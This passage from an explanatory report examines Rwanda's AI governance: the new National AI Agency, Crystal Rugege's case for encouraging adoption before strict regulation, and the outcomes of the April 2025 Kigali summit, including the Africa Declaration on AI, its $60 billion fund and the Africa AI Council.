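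The hub also has an internal safety role. In an undated advertisement, *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*, the Rwanda Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution sought someone to assess and audit every AI system the hub develops or deploys, set standards for documenting models, and check that datasets are representative. This gives the centre a practical part in AI safety, which the policy had left to RURA and the ministry. But the auditor would report to the hub's director, who is responsible for getting the applications into use, and the advertisement mentions no outside review.

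### Why the government created an agency

Ingabire argued for the National AI Agency on the grounds that "readiness is not the same as delivery". She cited the lack of a single coordinator and the competition between countries for computing power, skilled people and investment, and said that countries that moved early would gain the industries and well-paid jobs.

She gave the agency five problems to solve: slow implementation, too little usable data, insufficient computing power, difficulty attracting talent, and weak investment in a local AI industry. The agency is supposed to help ministries choose uses for AI and take them beyond experiments. Companies may get expertise, partnerships and possibly shared computing facilities from it. Its mandate also includes research, training, ethics and safety, and international work.

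Ingabire said the agency would build on C4IR Rwanda rather than replace it. In her account, the centre works on policy, brings organisations together and tests rules for new technologies, while the agency handles implementation, infrastructure and commercial growth.

The agency is to coordinate AI work and support governance, both of which overlap with the centre's role, and its responsibility for ethics and safety overlaps with RURA's. The centre had already moved into implementation through the health project, its planned innovation lab and the hub. If the agency takes over that work, the centre will move back towards its original job of advising on policy and running small pilots.

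The first senior appointments suggest this. Kagame chose three officials on 27 October 2026. Twagirayezu, the chief operations officer, came directly from the hub. Jessica Ingabire, who studied technology policy at MIT and once worked as an analyst in the president's office, became chief delivery officer. Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships. allAfrica's report on the appointments does not name a chief executive or a law establishing the agency.

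The hub's position is unclear. The job advertisement presents it as part of C4IR Rwanda, while allAfrica calls it an existing programme of the ICT ministry on which the agency will build. Both can be true, because the ministry hosts the centre. Ingabire also said the agency would use the centre's existing initiatives, so a transfer of the hub to the agency is plausible, but the government does not appear to have announced one.

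### Doubts about delivery and skills

Rwandan commentators mostly welcomed the agency but worried about whether it would deliver. A New Times editorial, republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), called it a logical next step but agreed with the minister that readiness was not enough. Nkurunziza (2026) pointed out in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* that the government had not published the agency's structure or timetable when the Cabinet approved it. By the time the three officials were appointed, the policy was in the fourth year of its five-year timetable.

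Skills may be the hardest problem. The commentator Carl Mabuka wrote on allAfrica that when he once needed someone to adapt a language model to natural-sounding Kinyarwanda, he could think of only two people in Kigali who could do it, and both were booked for the year. This is one man's experience, but it fits the minister's own complaint about talent. It is harder to reconcile with her claim, quoted by Nkurunziza, that 70% of the policy concerns skills. Moses Mugisha gives the same figure, probably taken from her claim.

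Better general models may reduce the need for some of this specialist work, as GPT-4o did for translation in the health project. Rwanda would still need people who can test those models on local cases and notice when they are wrong.

In August 2026, young developers told The New Times that they needed better infrastructure and more opportunities in the private sector to turn their software into businesses, according to allAfrica. One of them, Samuel Mizero, called the agency timely. He runs UMVA AI, which gives young programmers access to AI coding tools. Shared computing facilities could significantly help firms like his, but Ingabire has described them only as a possibility.

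## What does Rugege argue about AI governance, and what did the Kigali summit produce?

Crystal Rugege argues that Rwanda should encourage the use of AI before regulating it strictly, and that Africa should have more say in how the world governs it. Her centre and the ICT ministry worked with the Forum to host the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, partly to increase Africa's influence. The summit ended with the non-binding Africa Declaration on AI, which endorsed an Africa AI Council and announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The council now has members and has met, but the fund does not appear to have raised any money by late 2026.

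### Policy first, strict rules later

Rugege told Brookings in October 2024 that AI adoption in Rwanda was still low, so "strong governance instruments are not really appropriate". She said that nobody knew enough about how AI would affect the country, and that the government therefore wanted a policy that would encourage innovation, with guardrails to make AI safe, inclusive and responsible.

There are two arguments for delaying a strict law. If few people use AI, the law has little harm to prevent, and if officials do not yet know what the harms will be, they may write the wrong law. The second argument is stronger, because low adoption does little to protect the people AI does reach. For example, a fault in Babyl's triage tool could have hurt many patients while AI was still rare in Rwanda, and a biased lending model at a single large bank could do similar damage.

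Waiting is also risky because institutions take years to build. The slow drafting of the AI policy and the missing Responsible AI Office suggest as much. If Rwanda starts drafting a law only when AI is common, ministries and companies may already depend on systems that the law would forbid.

Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, warned of AI systems that make African countries dependent and extract their data while the value goes elsewhere. These harms are easiest to prevent at the start, because governments largely settle such matters in their first contracts with suppliers, and the terms are hard to change once adoption is high.

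Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect the risks of advanced AI to hit Africa disproportionately hard and want the region to build its own expertise to deal with them. Rugege could accept this without giving up her position, since a government can train people to test AI systems long before it passes an AI law. In the interview, however, she mentioned safety only as one aim of the guardrails and did not discuss severe risks.

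Her argument is weakest on surveillance. A state can use AI to watch people even if hardly any companies or citizens have adopted it. Rwanda's policy promotes AI in government, and Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye found that the state treats control of data as a national security matter. The data protection office, which would have to object to any abuse, is part of the National Cyber Security Authority. Rugege talked to Brookings about consent and the burden on small firms, but not about limits on the state's use of AI. A stricter law would not solve this unless someone independent of the government could enforce it.

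Rugege has good replies to some of these objections. Rwanda already has some rules, since its data protection law applies to AI systems that handle personal data. She had also seen how easily a country can copy a European law that suits its small firms poorly, and a general AI law written in 2023 would probably have had the same fault. Regulators can instead add rules where AI comes into use, as the National Bank did for financial institutions in 2026. Trials can supply the missing knowledge, as the silent trial with health workers was meant to do.

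These replies work better for banks and hospitals, which already have regulators, than for the police or the security services. Rugege also did not say how much adoption would justify stronger rules, a question that is becoming more pressing as her centre's AI Scaling Hub tries to raise adoption.

### Access, local needs and representation

When asked for advice to policymakers, Rugege gave three priorities: electricity and an internet connection, affordable data and devices, and applications that are useful to people and work in their language and circumstances. She said about 97% of Rwandans had access to broadband, but much remained to be done on adoption and usability.

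In African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025), Menzi Ndhlovu, a political analyst in Cape Town, doubts that Africa has the capacity to focus on AI while it still lacks sufficient telephone and electricity networks. Okolo (2025) partly answers this concern in *AI is not Africa's savior*, arguing that taking part in AI requires investment in power, telecoms and education, which would benefit people even if the AI boom ended. She still warns governments not to let excitement about AI distract them from development needs unrelated to it.

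Okolo also agrees with Rugege that AI should fit local conditions, and is more specific about how. She recommends small language models for phone users and techniques that let AI run on modest hardware with poor connections.

Rugege argues that Africa is underrepresented in AI governance, and she bases this partly on the size of its future workforce. She also told Brookings that the continent holds a third of the natural resources needed for the global AI supply chain.

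Representation has improved since she spoke. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, set up the AI for Good Global Commission. President Kagame co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and it has 44 founding members, according to allAfrica's *Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, counts eight African seats, or 18% of the total, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population. But a seat on a commission gives little control over the mainly American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models.

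### The summit of April 2025

The summit grew out of Rugege's argument about the workforce. Its theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend", and she told Brookings that the first edition would focus on talent. The programme also included sessions on data, health research, agriculture and quantum computing.

In an October 2024 interview, Rugege cited an estimate that AI could add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. By April, the summit programme put the figure at $2.9 trillion. We Are Tech Africa's *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* attributes the larger figure to the GSMA, the trade body of mobile phone operators, which has an interest in digital growth.

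Reported attendance at the summit differs by a factor of two. The New Times first reported over 1,000 participants, and Focus Gaming News' *President Kagame tells Africa to embrace AI at global AI summit* (2025) gave over 1,000 delegates from 45 nations. *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, from the African digital policy group CIPESA, gives 2,000 participants from 97 countries. The summit's own page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), lists more than 2,000 delegates, more than 1,000 of them international, and at least 97 nationalities. This probably explains the gap, as some reporters may have mistaken the international figure for the total. Nationality is not the same as country of residence, so the delegates may have come from fewer than 97 countries.

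The summit served partly to promote Rwanda. Yorktown Solutions, a Washington firm, distributed the summit page in the United States on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board, the government's investment agency.

Rugege had planned for about 100 African AI companies to show their products and pitch to investors. Darlington Akogo, who runs the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs and spoke at the summit, told African Business that the event had attracted money from development funders. He met a few venture capitalists looking for deals, but thought the high cost of running AI in Africa sometimes put them off. The Gates Foundation's pledge to the AI Scaling Hub fits his account of development funding.

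Okolo, who was also on the programme, noticed that several prominent funders were missing, particularly European and North American development agencies. She attributes their absence to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an inference that the timing makes plausible. She also objected to the hype. Participants at a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Rugege's priorities are much more sober and start with electricity.

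### What the declaration contains

Rugege presented the Africa Declaration on AI at the end of the summit. According to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025), three organisations facilitated the drafting: the Kenyan technology company Qhala, the centre, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development. The Gates Foundation supported the launch. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the summit, describes the declaration in *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* as combining elements of earlier African Union, Smart Africa and UN documents.

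AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text, which has seven groups of commitments.

| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education for young people, stronger PhD programmes, public AI literacy and an African AI Scientific Panel |
| Data | Open datasets and AI models for health care, agriculture, education and climate adaptation |
| Computing capacity | Regional data centres on a fast shared network, with affordable access for universities and start-ups |
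| Markets | Regional hubs for AI companies and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National policies in line with the African Union's AI strategy, shared policy tools and frameworks for cross-border data |
| Cooperation | An Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee |

The signatories committed to both open datasets and a fair share of the benefits for Africans. These goals can conflict, because foreign companies can use open datasets as easily as African companies can. Chenayi Mutambasere, a development economist, told African Business that Africa could lose much of the value of its data without a proper framework for governing it. As one compromise, Rwanda's health project requires applicants for its data to offer something in return.

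The declaration calls for "sovereign" infrastructure, but the largest private computing project announced around the summit relies on Nvidia, an American supplier. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, planned to install Nvidia's systems in its South African data centres by June 2025, then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Cassava announced the plan shortly before the summit, so it did not result from the declaration.

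Severe risks from advanced AI get little attention in the declaration. The preamble refers to the earlier AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the principles call for safeguards against harm. The scientific panel is supposed to promote research on risks as well as opportunities. But the declaration contains no commitment to test powerful models, report serious accidents or prepare for a loss of human control.

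### Who signed, and does it bind them?

The 54 signatories on the published list are 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. CIL (2025), a newsletter from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, gives the same breakdown. Okolo counts only 49 states, but she may have used an earlier list.

Three of the African Union's 55 members are missing: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. Congo's absence is unsurprising given its conflict with Rwanda. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain, because the centre listed the country's education minister among the summit's "thought leaders".

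It is unclear whether each government signed separately. The declaration refers to "the undersigned ministers and officials", but the published version lists countries and organisations, not the people who signed for them. African Business reported that delegates signed it at the end of the event but did not name them.

Nothing in the declaration makes its commitments legally binding. It uses "we shall" throughout, as a treaty might, but sets no deadlines, ratification process, reporting duties, or penalties for inaction. lcbackerblog's *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Steve Mbego of the magazine CIO Africa, who called the declaration bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts". Okolo notes that earlier international AI declarations also had little transparency about how governments would carry them out.

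### The $60 billion fund

Early reports overstated the fund's progress. African Business reported a resolution establishing it, and lcbackerblog wrote that states had pledged the money. The declaration says only that a fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital, and it lists no contributions from any country. Rugege described the fund as an ambition when she presented it.

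The sum is large for the governments involved, so most of it would have to come from companies, foundations and foreign lenders. If the 52 states divided it equally, Rwanda's share would be about $1.15 billion, roughly 8% of its 2023 GDP and 15 times the estimated cost of its AI policy.

There is no public sign that any of them has committed money to the Kigali fund. Meanwhile, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving their separate "AI 10 Billion Initiative" into delivery in October 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). A month later, Akinwumi Adesina, the bank's former president, proposed a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). He would have had less reason to propose this if the Kigali fund were already investing.

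### The Africa AI Council

The council has made more progress, though slowly. Smart Africa announced it before the summit, and ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* reported that its 15 members would be named in Kigali. But Smart Africa was still taking nominations in September 2025. It named the members on 18 November, after receiving more than 400 applications, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

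Seven of the council's members are ICT ministers, including Rwanda's Paula Ingabire. The other eight are classed as independent, but four work for Google, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation or the regional arm of the French telecoms company Orange. These four know the industry and may bring in money, but they also make it harder for the council to give disinterested advice on data ownership or dependence on foreign suppliers. The other four independent members include Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, and Chenai Chair, who directs a hub for African languages.

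The council can only make recommendations. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reported in March that the council had held its first in-person meeting in Barcelona, alongside the mobile industry's annual trade fair. A Smart Africa official spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but Wolfenden mentions no specific decision and no money.

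On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to support the council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Experts and officials will work in short bursts on one practical question at a time, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The announcement gave no dates for the first burst. Wiaterek and her co-authors had asked the council to convene a temporary group on AI safety. None of the six groups is devoted to safety, though the governance group could take it up.

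The Africa Public Interest AI Council is a separate body with a similar name. Njaaga writes in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that it will advise governments on matters such as public participation, data ownership and the risks AI poses to democracy.

### The promised second summit

Rugege told Brookings that the Kigali summit would be "the first of many", held "either annually or biannually". Closing the event, she asked participants to make sure they could report progress when they next met, in the form of infrastructure, partnerships and larger companies. In August 2025, Okolo wrote that the organisers were preparing a second summit.

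The next summit does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. The Pan African AI Summit scheduled for Accra that September was a different event, though allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026) listed the head of Smart Africa as a speaker. An annual summit would have been due in April 2026. If Rugege used "biannually" to mean every two years, the organisers have until April 2027.
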